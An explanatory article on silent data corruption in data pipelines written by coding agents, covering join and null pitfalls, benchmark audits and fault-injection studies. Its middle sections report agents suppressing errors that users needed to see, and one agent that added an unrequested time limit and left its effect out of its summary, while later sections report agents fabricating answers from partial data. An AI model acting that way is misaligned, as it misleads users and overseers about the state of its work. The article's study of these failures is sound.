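# Silent data corruption in pipelines written by coding agents

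## What silent data corruption is

Silent data corruption happens when a data pipeline finishes without raising an error but produces an incorrect table. A data pipeline is code that reads data from one or more sources, transforms it and writes tables for other people or programs to use, such as the nightly job that turns a shop's orders into a sales report. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) gives the typical example of a filter that removes 95% of the rows without raising an error. Coding agents now write a good deal of pipeline code. A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the output and revises the code in a loop.

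A silent failure is a run that finishes without an error or warning but produces a wrong result. In a loud failure, the run crashes, raises an error or delivers nothing, so someone knows it failed. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for data work, also calls a run silent if it times out without useful output. To the user, that failure is loud, because the expected table never arrives. *ArrivalBench* (2026), a benchmark for pipelines that agents write, scores wrong answers and crashes separately, because labeling code only "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't show which of the two the user got.

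"Silent data corruption" has an older meaning in hardware engineering, where it refers to undetected errors in processors and storage. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, trace such errors to defective chips, and *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) collects cases from storage systems at CERN and NetApp. A pipeline can also corrupt data on hardware that works perfectly, because its code can write wrong values that the disk then stores exactly as written. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that for agents in general, an integrity check can confirm that a stored item is intact, but whether the item is correct depends on where it came from and what it means.

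### From download to report

Suppose a shop wants its monthly revenue by region. The pipeline downloads two files and loads one into an orders table and the other into a customers table. Each column of a table holds one kind of value, and each row represents one thing, here an order or a customer. What a row represents is called the table's grain. A key is one or more columns that identify a row or match rows between tables. In the orders table, `order_id` identifies the order, and `customer_id` matches it to a row in the customers table. A cell with a missing value holds a null. A null amount means that nobody recorded the amount, whereas an amount of zero means the order was free.

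The code first filters the orders, keeping the month's sales and dropping cancellations. The orders table has no region column, so the code next does a join, which puts rows from two tables side by side where their keys match. An inner join keeps only rows with a match in both tables. A left join keeps every row of the first table and fills the second table's columns with nulls where there is no match. An aggregation then collapses many rows into one figure per group, here the sum of the amounts in each region. The code writes those sums to a report table, which a manager opens, and the job runs again the next month on new files.

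A careful author adds tests that run the pipeline, or one step of it, on a known input and compare the output with an expected value. If the two differ, the test fails and prints the difference.

### An order with no customer

Suppose the month has four orders, and order 1003 came through a guest checkout that recorded no customer identifier.

| order_id | customer_id | amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
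| 1001 | C1 | 120 |
| 1002 | C2 | 80 |
| 1003 | null | 200 |
| 1004 | C1 | 50 |

The customers table has two rows, C1 in the North and C2 in the South. The agent writes an inner join on `customer_id`, sums by region and delivers this report.

| region | revenue |
| --- | --- |
| North | 170 |
| South | 80 |

The shop sold goods for 450, but the report adds up to 250. Both regions appear, no cell is empty, and the amounts are plausible. A manager with no other figure to check against has no reason to doubt the report.

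The join worked as defined. According to the manual for the PostgreSQL database system, an inner join outputs one row for each pair of rows from the two tables that satisfies the matching condition. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a comparison with a null is never true, so order 1003 matches no customer and is left out of the output. The database raises no error because a row is allowed to have no matches.

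A left join would have kept the order, with a null region. In SQL, the sum by region would then show a third line, with 200 beside a blank name, which somebody might question. Crunchy Data's *Joins Between Tables*, a copy of the PostgreSQL tutorial, uses a left join in the same way to bring back weather records for Hayward, a town with no matching row in the table of cities. This fix is less reliable in pandas, the usual Python library for tables, because a grouped sum there leaves out rows with a null group by default. The order would be in the joined table but still missing from the totals.

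The version that loses rows is also the shortest to write, because JOIN alone means an inner join in PostgreSQL and the merge function in pandas defaults to one too. However, pandas matches null keys with each other, and PostgreSQL does not. If the customers table contained a junk row with a null identifier and the region South, pandas would keep order 1003 and count it under the South. The South would then show 280, which would be wrong even though the grand total would be right.

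### Where failures enter

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) classifies these failures by the type of mistake: the agent picked the wrong data, transformed it wrongly, miscalculated, delivered the wrong kind of output, or used data that it had made up or could not support. Khurana separates failures of code, meaning, data quality and planning. For deciding where to look, it is more useful to classify failures by which of five points the mistake enters the pipeline.

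Data can be corrupted as the code reads it. A download may stop after the first page of results, or a parser may turn the postcode 02139 into the number 2139. Sometimes the code supplies made-up data. *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, describes a journal app in which the agent had put a placeholder where the access key for an outside service belonged. The call failed, and the app showed the user a stock sentence about having had a good day instead of a summary of the day's entry. A pipeline with the same flaw would deliver a table of default values.

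Order 1003 disappeared during filtering and joining. A filter for the country "United States" returns an empty table, not an error, if the column holds "USA". Joins can also multiply rows. Yan and colleagues, whose main experiments ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, describe an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without a key and delivered a well-formed table of 25 rows, pairing every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other. In another of their cases, an inner join dropped a whole year from the data.

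A calculation can be wrong even when the rows are right. SQL and pandas both give 150 as the mean of 100, 200 and a null, because they leave the null out of both the sum and the count. If the null stood for a customer who bought nothing, the mean should have been 100.

Other pipelines work correctly when the agent hands them over but produce errors when they load data again. *ArrivalBench* covers data that arrive late, twice, out of order or in a replay. If a job appends whatever it downloads, running it a second time on Monday's file doubles the revenue recorded for Monday. Inspecting the table after the first run would not reveal this problem.

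Finally, the agent may misread the request. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, imagine an analyst who asks for the region whose active customers brought in the most revenue on average last quarter, not counting trial accounts. Several of the errors they list fall under the earlier points, such as joining on a customer's name instead of a stable identifier, forgetting to filter out the trial accounts, or computing a total instead of an average. But the code may also take "last quarter" to mean the calendar quarter when the company means its fiscal one. Each operation is then correct, but the table covers the wrong quarter. DAPLab gives the example of a shop that takes 10% off the whole cart when an order exceeds $40. The agent may apply the discount only to single items above $40, so a cart with a $30 item and a $50 item comes to $75 instead of $72.

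Models tend to repeat misreadings of this sort. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined software fixes from four models, including GPT-5 and Llama 4, and found that when a model silently failed a task, it produced nearly the same wrong fix on each run. Several models failed some of the same tasks because the obvious reading of the problem was wrong. The study covered software fixes rather than data pipelines, but a request for "last quarter" also has an obvious reading that may be wrong.

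### Why an agent's loop leaves silent failures in place

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. The model receives the user's request as text, then outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to run a script. If it outputs a tool call, the surrounding program executes the call, appends the result to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final message, which ends the turn.

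So the model works from the request and whatever its commands print. A crash prints an error message, usually with the line where it happened, and the next attempt can start from there. A failed test prints the expected and actual values. But when the faulty join loses order 1003, no message reports the loss, and unless the agent asks for a row count or looks at the rows, it sees the same text as it would after a correct join.

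The retry step in Khurana's system has this asymmetry. The agent tries its code on 10 rows, then 100, then 1,000, then all of them. If the code fails, the model gets the error message and writes a new version; if it runs, the agent moves up to the next size. A dropped row does not trigger a retry, and Khurana adds a separate monitor to look for row loss. In a loop like this, the agent repairs the mistakes that produce error messages, so after many rounds the remaining mistakes are mostly silent.

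The loop can also turn a visible failure into a silent one. Suppose the amount column contains the text "1,200" and the conversion to a number crashes. The agent could strip the comma, but it could also stop the error by telling pandas to put a null wherever the conversion fails, and the next sum would then skip the order. DAPLab's researchers built more than 15 applications with five agents and tools and reported that the agents prioritized runnable code over correctness and repeatedly suppressed errors that the user needed to see. They finished testing in November 2025. Two of the tools used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. People also write such code. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a live agent system in which a summary function counted only the checks with the status "fail". A check that crashed had the status "error", so the function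 ignored it and the audit printed "all invariants hold".

In the Marginally Interesting blog post *Coding Agents doing Science... not well*, Mikio Braun blames training, which he says gives the models a software engineer's outlook, in which no error message means success. Braun's agent had put a 30-second limit on a simulation without being asked. The simulation hit the limit in 9 of 20 cases, and the agent's summary left this out. This is one user's experience, and his explanation is a guess. The loop would encourage the same behavior whatever the model's outlook, because it gives the agent a reason to recheck its work only when something visibly breaks.

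Tests help when somebody has written down the right answer. When the agent writes both the pipeline and the tests, the same misreading can end up in both. If the agent wrongly assumed that revenue includes cancelled orders, its test will check for a total that includes them, and the test will pass.

### How an error reaches later tables

A finished table soon becomes an input to later steps. In the shop, the joined orders feed the regional report, a commission table for the sales staff and next year's forecast, so all three now lack order 1003. Comparing them would give false reassurance because they agree with one another. The regional report can't be traced back to the missing order either, since aggregation has reduced it to two rows with no order identifiers. In the dependability engineering terms that Wang and colleagues use, the fault is the choice of an inner join, the error is the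 joined table that is one row short, and the failure occurs when the shop pays somebody the wrong commission, possibly weeks after the fault.

The same thing happens within a single working session. For *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), human annotators reviewed failed runs of coding agents on command-line tasks. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, while the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. One agent, running on GPT-5, had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository had no effect and printed nothing. A successful move prints nothing either, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. It wrote every page in the wrong folder until step 23, when the version-control program git stopped with an error because the folder was not a repository. The other models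 in the study were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

Git eventually rejected the operation, but operations on tables seldom fail, because a sum over three orders is as valid as a sum over four. Zhou and colleagues note that when a later step does crash, the error message often describes a symptom and gives little evidence of the step that caused it. Suppose the customer download stopped early and left out everyone in the West. The inner join drops their orders, so the report has no row for the West, and the forecast script crashes when it looks for one. The error message identifies the line with the lookup, and an agent can clear the error by setting the West's revenue to zero.

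## How often agent-written data work is silently wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and most benchmarks give an agent the same zero for a crash as for a wrong table. The score alone therefore does not show how often an agent fails silently. To count silent failures, somebody has to sort the failed runs. Yan and colleagues did this for DS-STAR, an agent that studies its input files, drafts a plan and repeatedly checks the plan against its own code and results.

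The auditors ran DS-STAR on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with up to 25 rounds of decisions per task. The 1,054 tasks came from three benchmarks: 104 from KramaBench, which asks questions about large collections of mixed files; 500 from DA-Code, which covers data cleaning, exploration and machine learning; and 450 from DABStep, which covers financial data. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of those, it delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no problem. In 84, it delivered nothing. In the other 91, it delivered something that the auditors did not class as a silent failure.

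### Three denominators

The 405 silent failures make a different percentage depending on what one divides them by.

| Divide 405 by | Result | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 580 runs that scored zero | 69.8% | When the agent fails, how often does nobody get a warning? |
| 970 delivered results | 41.8% | When a result arrives, how often is it silently wrong? |
| 1,054 tasks | 38.4% | When someone assigns a task, how often does a silently wrong result come back? |

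The 69.8% figure is the most striking but the least useful, because it is the share of failures that were silent, not the share of tasks that failed silently. An agent that failed only 10 tasks in 1,000, seven of them silently, would have about the same figure as one that fails often, but its tables would be far safer to use.

The 41.8% rate excludes runs that delivered nothing, so it is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to trust a finished table. The 38.4% rate, which includes those runs, is more useful to a manager deciding whether to give an agent a batch of jobs. The two rates are close for DS-STAR because it nearly always delivers something. They would be far apart for an agent that crashes often. If it delivered 500 tables for 1,000 tasks and 250 of them were wrong, the rate would be 25% of tasks but 50% of tables.

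Even 41.8% is probably too low for these tasks, because Yan and colleagues audited only the runs that scored zero. At least one benchmark, KramaBench, gives partial credit, so a result with half its figures right could score 0.5 and go unaudited. DS-STAR had the lowest combined rate of silent failures and missing deliveries of the six existing agents compared, at 46.4% of tasks; the highest was 83.0%. The Fail Loudly runtime, which checks operations while the agent works, reduced the number of silent failures to 289.

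The auditors sorted mistakes into five types. Wrong scope or selection affected 17.6% of delivered results, wrong transformation affected 12.4%, and wrong calculation, wrong output, and fabricated or unsupported data together affected another 11.8%. So about 170 of the 405 failures were mistakes about which data to use, which checking the arithmetic would not catch.

All these counts are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On KramaBench, Yan and colleagues also ran DS-STAR with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and its score rose only from 0.484 to 0.530.

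### What happens when the crashes stop

Fixing crashes produces more right answers, but it can also produce more silent failures. The clearest example comes from *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini 500 questions in plain English, had it write a database query for each, and ran the queries on a live Oracle database of customers, orders and suppliers. This setup is simpler than a coding agent, and OpenAI has since released far stronger models. But the researchers recorded whether each query ran and then compared its result with a reference answer, so their scoring separates crashes from wrong answers.

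At first the model had to guess table and column names. It mostly guessed wrong, and Oracle rejected the queries. The researchers then added a tool that looks up the real names, puts them in the prompt and checks the finished query against them.

| | Right | Ran but wrong | Crashed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the real names | 11 | 1 | 488 |
| With the real names | 313 | 174 | 13 |

The tool greatly improved accuracy, but it also raised the number of silent failures from 1 to 174. With the tool, 36% of the queries that ran gave a wrong answer, whereas a user of the earlier system would have learned almost at once that it didn't work.

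Mishra and colleagues inspected the outputs and estimate that 60–70% of the 174 errors were in aggregation, where the query left out a grouping column or summed at the wrong grain. Another 15–20% joined tables on the wrong keys or through the wrong intermediate table. The last 15–20% dropped or inverted a filter, especially when the question contained a negation or a relative date. The system also retried queries whose result differed from the reference answer, but this corrected none of the 174, even though a real user would have no reference answer to trigger the retry.

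A newer model did better but showed the same pattern. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write programs that answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. A typical question asks for the gap between female and male unemployment. She ran each question three times under each of four conditions, for 360 runs in total. She counted an answer as right only if the program ran and the dataset, filters, shape, values and unit were all correct, and she reported crashes separately.

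| What the model received | Programs that ran, of 90 | Silently wrong, of those that ran |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question and the dataset's name | 71 | 64.8% |
| Also a card explaining the dataset's codes | 69 | 33.3% |
| Also up to two retries, with error messages | 90 | 23.3% |
| The card and the same retries, without error messages | 87 | 20.7% |

The card helped most with choosing the right data, cutting the number of runs with wrong filters from 39 to 4. Retries then raised the number of right answers from 46 to 69 of 90. The last two rows show two ways Necula handled a failed program, either showing the model the error message or sending the original request again. Both ended with 69 right answers. The error messages helped a few more programs run but did not make the answers more accurate. This fits the earlier account of the agent's loop, in which a crash gives the model information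 about its code but not about whether it picked the right statistic.

Of the 21 silent failures that remained with retries and error messages, nine had the wrong shape and six had the wrong unit, errors a careful reader might notice. The other six, four with wrong values and two with wrong filters, would be harder to spot. Necula classified each run by the first fault found in scoring, so some answers with the wrong shape may also have had wrong numbers.

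### Benchmarks that combine crashes and wrong answers

Most benchmarks for data agents report a single score. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu et al., 2026) tests agents on 100 jobs reconstructed from the production code of professional data engineers. Data-eng-bench, built by the database company Snowflake and its partner Bespoke Labs, has 103 jobs that all run on one retail data warehouse with 579 source tables. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar et al., 2026) introduces the Data Agent Benchmark, a set of 104 questions that each need data from at least two databases. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) contains 68 long analysis sessions with 2,225 requests in total.

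| Benchmark | Best result | Other models tested | Does the scoring separate wrong answers from crashes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DataClawEval | GPT 5.5, 74.9 points of 100 | 15, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Only in an appendix, for runs under 50 points |
| data-eng-bench | Opus 5, 73.8% of tasks | GPT 5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5 | No |
| Data Agent Benchmark | 57% of questions | The three tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
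| LongDS-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48.45% of requests | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 | No |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models than the ones in the table.

When a benchmark score is the share of tasks passed, subtracting it from 100% gives an upper limit on the rate of silent failures that the tests could detect. On data-eng-bench, Opus 5 passed 73.8% of attempts, so the limit is 26.2%. Snowflake runs between 10 and 50 hidden checks on the finished tables, and a task passes only if every check does. Opus 5 passed 64.1% of the 103 tasks on all three attempts. To average 73.8%, it must have passed at least 15 more tasks on only one or two of the three attempts. These figures come from Snowflake's own agent program, CoCo, which the company was comparing with its competitors. With Anthropic's program, Claude Code, the same model passed 69.6%.

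The scripts that grade the Data Agent Benchmark are more lenient, accepting any response that contains the right answer, even if it also contains wrong information. Even so, the best agent answered only 57% of the questions correctly. Ma and colleagues trace 90% of the wrong answers to a bad plan or a faulty implementation, and few to the choice of data. This seems to be the opposite of the DS-STAR audit, where scope and selection caused the most problems. The difference is probably due in part to labeling, because a wrong filter could count as a selection error in one scheme and an implementation error in the other. Husain (2026), in *Evals for Data Agents*, cites a talk by Shankar reporting that agents often wrote a plan first and kept to it even after the data contradicted it.

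Of these four benchmarks, only DataClawEval has a count of silent failures, which Meng and colleagues made among the low-scoring runs. Of 1,600 runs, 292 scored below 50 points. In 102 of these, the program finished but wrote a wrong table, and the other 190 raised at least one error. Taken at face value, silent failures made up 6.4% of all runs, far below DS-STAR's 38.4%.

That comparison makes the agents look better than they are. If an agent hits a syntax error, fixes it and then delivers a wrong table, the run isn't counted among the 102, even though the user never sees the error. Excluding the 79 runs that reached the time limit before producing their output, between 102 and 213 of the low-scoring runs may have delivered a wrong table, which is 7–14% of the runs that finished in time. The cutoff of 50 points also leaves out some wrong tables. In most tasks the output is worth 70 points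 and the agent's working method 30, so an agent with full marks for method can reach 50 with less than a third of the marks for its output.

The failures were also concentrated. About a dozen of the 100 tasks accounted for roughly half of the low-scoring runs, while no model scored below 50 on 37 of the tasks. Jobs in HiveSQL, a query language for very large datasets, scored low 26.1% of the time, compared with 9.7% for MySQL, a widely used database.

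### Longer work, more wrong answers

In *DAComp*, Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025) scored the same pipelines in two ways to measure how much a wrong table affects the tables built from it. One score tests each table separately with correct inputs. The other gives a table no credit if any table it depends on is wrong. When GPT-5 built pipelines from scratch, it scored 61.98 on the first and 30.79 on the second. Neither score separates crashes from wrong values. GPT-5 is now an old model, but the drop comes from the dependence between tables, which better models also face.

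Xu and colleagues found something similar in long conversations. Each request in LongDS-Bench builds on earlier ones, for example by reusing a filter from ten requests before or undoing a change. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a session and the last. In the most common type of error, the agent handled the request correctly but started from a wrong earlier result. Agents also took about four fewer steps per request late in a session than early on, and the researchers suspect the agents were checking less. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged whether each answer was consistent with the reference. Human graders agreed with it 93% of the time, so grading errors cannot explain a drop of that size.

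A per-task rate doesn't transfer to a whole project. Suppose that in a chain of ten tables, each table is right 95% of the time when its inputs are right, and the errors are independent. The chance that the last table is right is then 0.95^10, or about 60%.

### Faulty answer keys

All of these figures are reliable only if the benchmark's own answers are correct, and often they aren't. Ma and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow, two well-known sets of database questions. If an agent produces a correct table but the answer key is wrong, the benchmark can count the table as a silent failure.

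The most thorough check of pipelines is *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026). Its predecessor, ELT-Bench, has 100 tasks in which an agent must load data from several sources into a warehouse and then write the code that transforms it into finished tables, 203 in all. In the original test, an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.5 got 2 of the 203 tables right. Zanoli and colleagues ran the same agent program with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got 46 right, or 22.66%. The agent now loaded the data correctly in 96 of the 100 tasks, so almost all of the failures were in the transformations. Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

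They then looked at the 81 tasks where the agent's tables failed the comparison, which contained 660 columns that did not match the answer key. For each column, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a query that would reproduce the expected values, and a data engineer reviewed all of its reports. In 82.7% of the 81 tasks, at least one mismatch was due to an error in the benchmark. Three other annotators sorted a sample of 50 columns and agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the error was in the agent's work or the benchmark.

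A single faulty column puts a whole task in the 82.7%, so that figure is easy to misread. Of the individual mismatches, the benchmark caused 33.0% and the agent caused the rest. Some of the benchmark's comparison scripts rejected correct values because of their format, such as a different way of writing true and false, and some of its column descriptions were ambiguous. For 30 columns, no reasonable query could reproduce the expected values.

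Zanoli and colleagues repaired the scripts, removed those 30 columns and scored the same agent again. It now had 66 tables right instead of 46, or 32.51%, which still left about two-thirds failing. The original scoring did not separate wrong tables from missing ones, but the audit's counts make this possible. Of the 157 tables that failed originally, 136 were in tasks where the agent had produced output, and 20 of them passed after the repairs.

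Incomplete output instructions can lower a score as much as wrong answers do. Necula first ran her Eurostat test without telling the model how to label the entries of a ranking, or whether to give units as codes or in words. The scoring program accepted only one form, so it rejected answers whose figures were correct. When she stated the required form, the score for runs with retries and error messages was 23.4 points higher.

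Benchmark errors could lower the DS-STAR figure. Every case in that audit had scored zero on a benchmark, so some of the 405 may well be correct answers. If about 15% were correct, matching the share of failing tables that the ELT-Bench repairs cleared, the rate among delivered results would drop from 41.8% to about 36%. If a third were correct, it would drop to 28%. These are only rough guides because the benchmarks differ.

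There are also reasons to treat the correction cautiously. Zanoli and colleagues examined only the columns that failed to match, so their repairs could do little except raise the score. They did not look for any wrong tables that had passed because the answer key contained the same mistake as the agent's work. They also kept the ambiguous descriptions on purpose, because real requests are ambiguous too. It may be unfair to mark an agent down for guessing the wrong meaning of "active customer", but a user whose agent makes the same guess still gets a wrong table.

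### From benchmarks to ordinary work

Benchmark tasks are hard by design. Benchmark makers remove or rewrite easy tasks because a test that every agent passes can't rank agents. Ma and colleagues say they adjusted the difficulty until their questions would separate the agents. They damaged clean public data, for example by writing the same amount as "1.5M" in one row and in words in another. The reviewers of LongDS-Bench revised requests they found too simple.

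Task difficulty strongly affects these rates. In the Oracle study by Mishra and colleagues, the final system correctly answered 96% of the simple questions and 95% of the medium ones, but only 40.7% of the complex ones. Complex questions made up 300 of the 500 and produced 178 of the 187 failures. On DABStep, DS-STAR got 86.1% of easy tasks right but only 22.8% of hard ones. Hard tasks make up 84% of that benchmark, so the overall score is 32.9%. If the proportions were reversed, the same agent would score about 76%.

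So a job that selects one month's orders and adds them up should go wrong much less often than these averages suggest, but that may not be true of a job that chains several joins and applies business rules at each step.

In other ways, benchmarks are easier than ordinary work. Ma and colleagues excluded open-ended questions and questions that depend on live outside services, because those have no single stable answer. Meng and colleagues started from real production code, but a language model generated the input tables, and experts had them revised until a deliberately broken version of the code gave a different result from the correct one. This makes the tests better, but it also means that bugs show up in the output more reliably than they would with ordinary data, where code that mishandles nulls can run correctly until the data contains one.

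People get these tasks wrong as well. On KramaBench, the human experts in Yan and colleagues' comparison scored 0.768, and DS-STAR scored 0.484. If a user rejects an agent's table that has a 40% risk of being wrong and gives the job to an analyst, the analyst's table may also be wrong.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models should do better, since a single change of model raised the number of correct tables on ELT-Bench from 2 to 46. It is harder to guess how much of the improvement would come from fewer silent failures, because the same change nearly solved data loading but left most of the transformed tables wrong.

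Nobody appears to have published a measured rate of silent failure in production pipelines. The closest evidence is the incident log in *When Errors Become Narratives*, which covers one live agent system and records at least 28 silent failures across 22 incidents. New ones kept appearing at a roughly constant pace as defenses accumulated. The log doesn't include the number of correct runs, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. It also covers only cases in which some part of the system registered an error that never reached a person in a usable form. It would leave out the order that vanished from the shop's report, because no part of the system registered anything. To measure a rate, a company would have to pick finished pipelines at random, have someone rebuild the tables independently, and count how many differ.

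## Whether agents notice bad data

Researchers test whether agents notice bad data by planting faults. They put a known error into an input file or into the output of one of the agent's tools, don't tell the agent, and log everything it does next. Because they know both the true value and the false one, they can see which ends up in the final answer and whether the agent looked at anything that would have exposed the error. A count of silent failures does not show whether the agent had a fair chance to catch its mistake. Researchers usually run the same task without the fault as well, since an agent may fail a task for other reasons.

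Catching a fault takes three abilities: seeing an anomaly, checking it and acting on it. In the shop example, an agent would see the anomaly by noticing that four orders went into the join and three came out. It would then check by listing the orders that have no matching customer, and act by putting order 1003 back or telling the manager that sales of 200 have no region. An agent can also run such a check routinely, without having seen anything odd.

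### A tool that returns a false value

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) put a small program between the agent and its tools. The agent's calculation runs normally, but the program alters the result before the agent reads it. One task asks which store had the highest revenue. The correct answer is Store B, with $450,000, but the altered output attributes that amount to Store A. The source table stays intact, and in the main experiment the program alters a result only once per run, so an agent that goes back to the rows can find the right answer.

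The numerical tasks use three kinds of corruption. Scaling multiplies a sum, mean, rate or count by a fixed factor. A sign flip turns a rise into a fall of the same size. A label swap attaches a correct number to the wrong name. A second set of tasks corrupts what the data mean, for example by swapping a trial's treatment and control groups or supplying an outdated description of the columns.

Tao and Yin score each run on several rates, of which four matter most here.

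| Rate | A run counts if |
| --- | --- |
| Detection | the final answer points out a specific conflict, implausible value or possible tool error |
| Validation | after receiving the false value, the agent gathers fresh evidence, such as recomputing from the rows |
| Recovery | the final answer is right, and the agent detected or validated |
| Blind compliance | the final answer is the false one, and the agent neither detected nor validated |

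The detection and validation rates are both shares of the runs in which a false value reached the agent. A vague remark that the result "may need verification" counts as neither.

The next table averages over three agent programs (LangGraph, smolagents and AutoGen), with 34 numerical tasks and 24 tasks about meaning.

| Model | Tasks | Right without the fault | Right with the fault | Blind compliance |
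| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Numerical | 99% | 49% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Meaning | 100% | 65% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Numerical | 99% | 78% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Meaning | 94% | 85% | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Numerical | 86% | 53% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Meaning | 100% | 67% | 35% |

The "right with the fault" column includes runs in which the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, so the drop understates the effect on agents that did receive a false value. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba have all released stronger models since.

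Agents failed most at checking. When the program scaled a number, agents validated in 21% of the exposed runs and recovered in 22%. Both rates were 21% for swapped labels in the tasks about meaning and 17% for swapped names in rankings. So agents that checked nearly always got the right answer, but most did not check, even though none of these tables had more than 12 rows. A sum that is 25% too high often looks like any other sum, and the error shows only when somebody adds up the rows again, so it would be a little unfair to say that the agents overlooked an anomaly.

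Agents did better when the fault concerned documentation. They validated in 67% of the runs with an outdated column description, and they never blindly accepted a swap of two columns' meanings. The sign flip has no usable results by itself because the program often flipped the first number in the output instead of the one that answered the question. Tao and Yin left it out of their comparison of corruptions.

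The detection rate is much less certain than the other rates. Two people read 200 runs, 77 of which contained a false value. The agent recovered in 60 of the 77, often because the set-up included a second attempt, but reported an anomaly in only one. An agent that quietly replaces a false value delivers a correct table, but nobody learns that the tool is faulty. Earlier audits found different rates of anomaly reports. One found four in 94 exposed runs. In another, the scoring program caught 3% of the reports that the annotators had marked and raised no false alarms, which implies at least 33 reports in 120 runs.

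### Agents that checked and still gave the false answer

Tao and Yin also tested a fault that could recur. Each time the agent made a relevant call, the program had a 25% to 100% chance of corrupting the result. In 101 of the 1,572 runs, the agent gathered fresh evidence and still gave the false answer.

Judging by the logs, most of these agents were misled rather than stubborn, since they had queried the same faulty source twice and received consistent false answers. In 78 of the 101 runs, every relevant check also returned corrupted output. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered output, but the researchers' automatic search found the right answer in that output in only one run. Similarly, an agent that reruns its own faulty join to confirm a total will get the same wrong total again.

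In a smaller experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 24 questions about public tables of penguins, cars and bicycle rentals, using a tool that returned each result in three formats. It answered 20 questions correctly when the researchers falsified only one of the formats, and none when they falsified all three. The researchers then had the model either start again or review its earlier work, and in both cases gave it a new copy of the result. When the new copy was accurate, all 48 new attempts and 47 of 48 reviews were correct, but none were correct when it was still false.

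The raw rows and the tool's other calculations were intact throughout, so the model could have checked a false mean by dividing the sum by the count. It never completed such a query in the runs where the fresh result was still false, although its instructions included a general warning that tool outputs might be inaccurate.

### Partial data and refusals

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, with one tool call set to go wrong in each run. Some of the nine faults are access refusals, such as a permission error, and others are ordinary breakdowns, such as a timeout. One returns only part of the data, or a degraded copy, as if the call had worked. A language model compared each final answer with the truth and graded it as correct, an honest failure (the agent reports that the data are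 unavailable, or gives no result) or a fabrication.

"Fabrication" is a strong word for some of these cases. One agent received half the rows of a sales file, added them up correctly and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750. The agent invented nothing, but this was still a silent failure for the person reading the figure.

Across 2,100 runs, the fabrication rate was 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 18.7% for Llama-3.1-70B and 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4. Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often, so an agent's accuracy is a poor predictor of how it fails. The Llama models date from 2024, and Anthropic has released much stronger models than Haiku 4.5.

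The type of fault mattered more than the model. Partial data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs and to honest failure in 22.2%. For permission errors, the figures were 15.3% and 78.1%. The 38.3% is probably too low, because the partial-data fault had nothing to cut in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired.

Those faults differ in more than what the agent reads. To isolate that factor, Kaynar and colleagues interrupted the same call in the same tasks and varied only what the call returned.

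| What the call returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A refusal | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The content of the reply must have caused the difference, since nothing else changed. With a refusal instead of partial data, agents fabricated less and answered correctly more often, while honest failures were about as common. This is presumably because the refusal prompted agents to look for the data elsewhere, which every task was designed to allow. The effect was large for DeepSeek, which fabricated in 25% of the partial-data runs and none of the refusal runs. It was small for the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which fabricated in 37% and 33% respectively.

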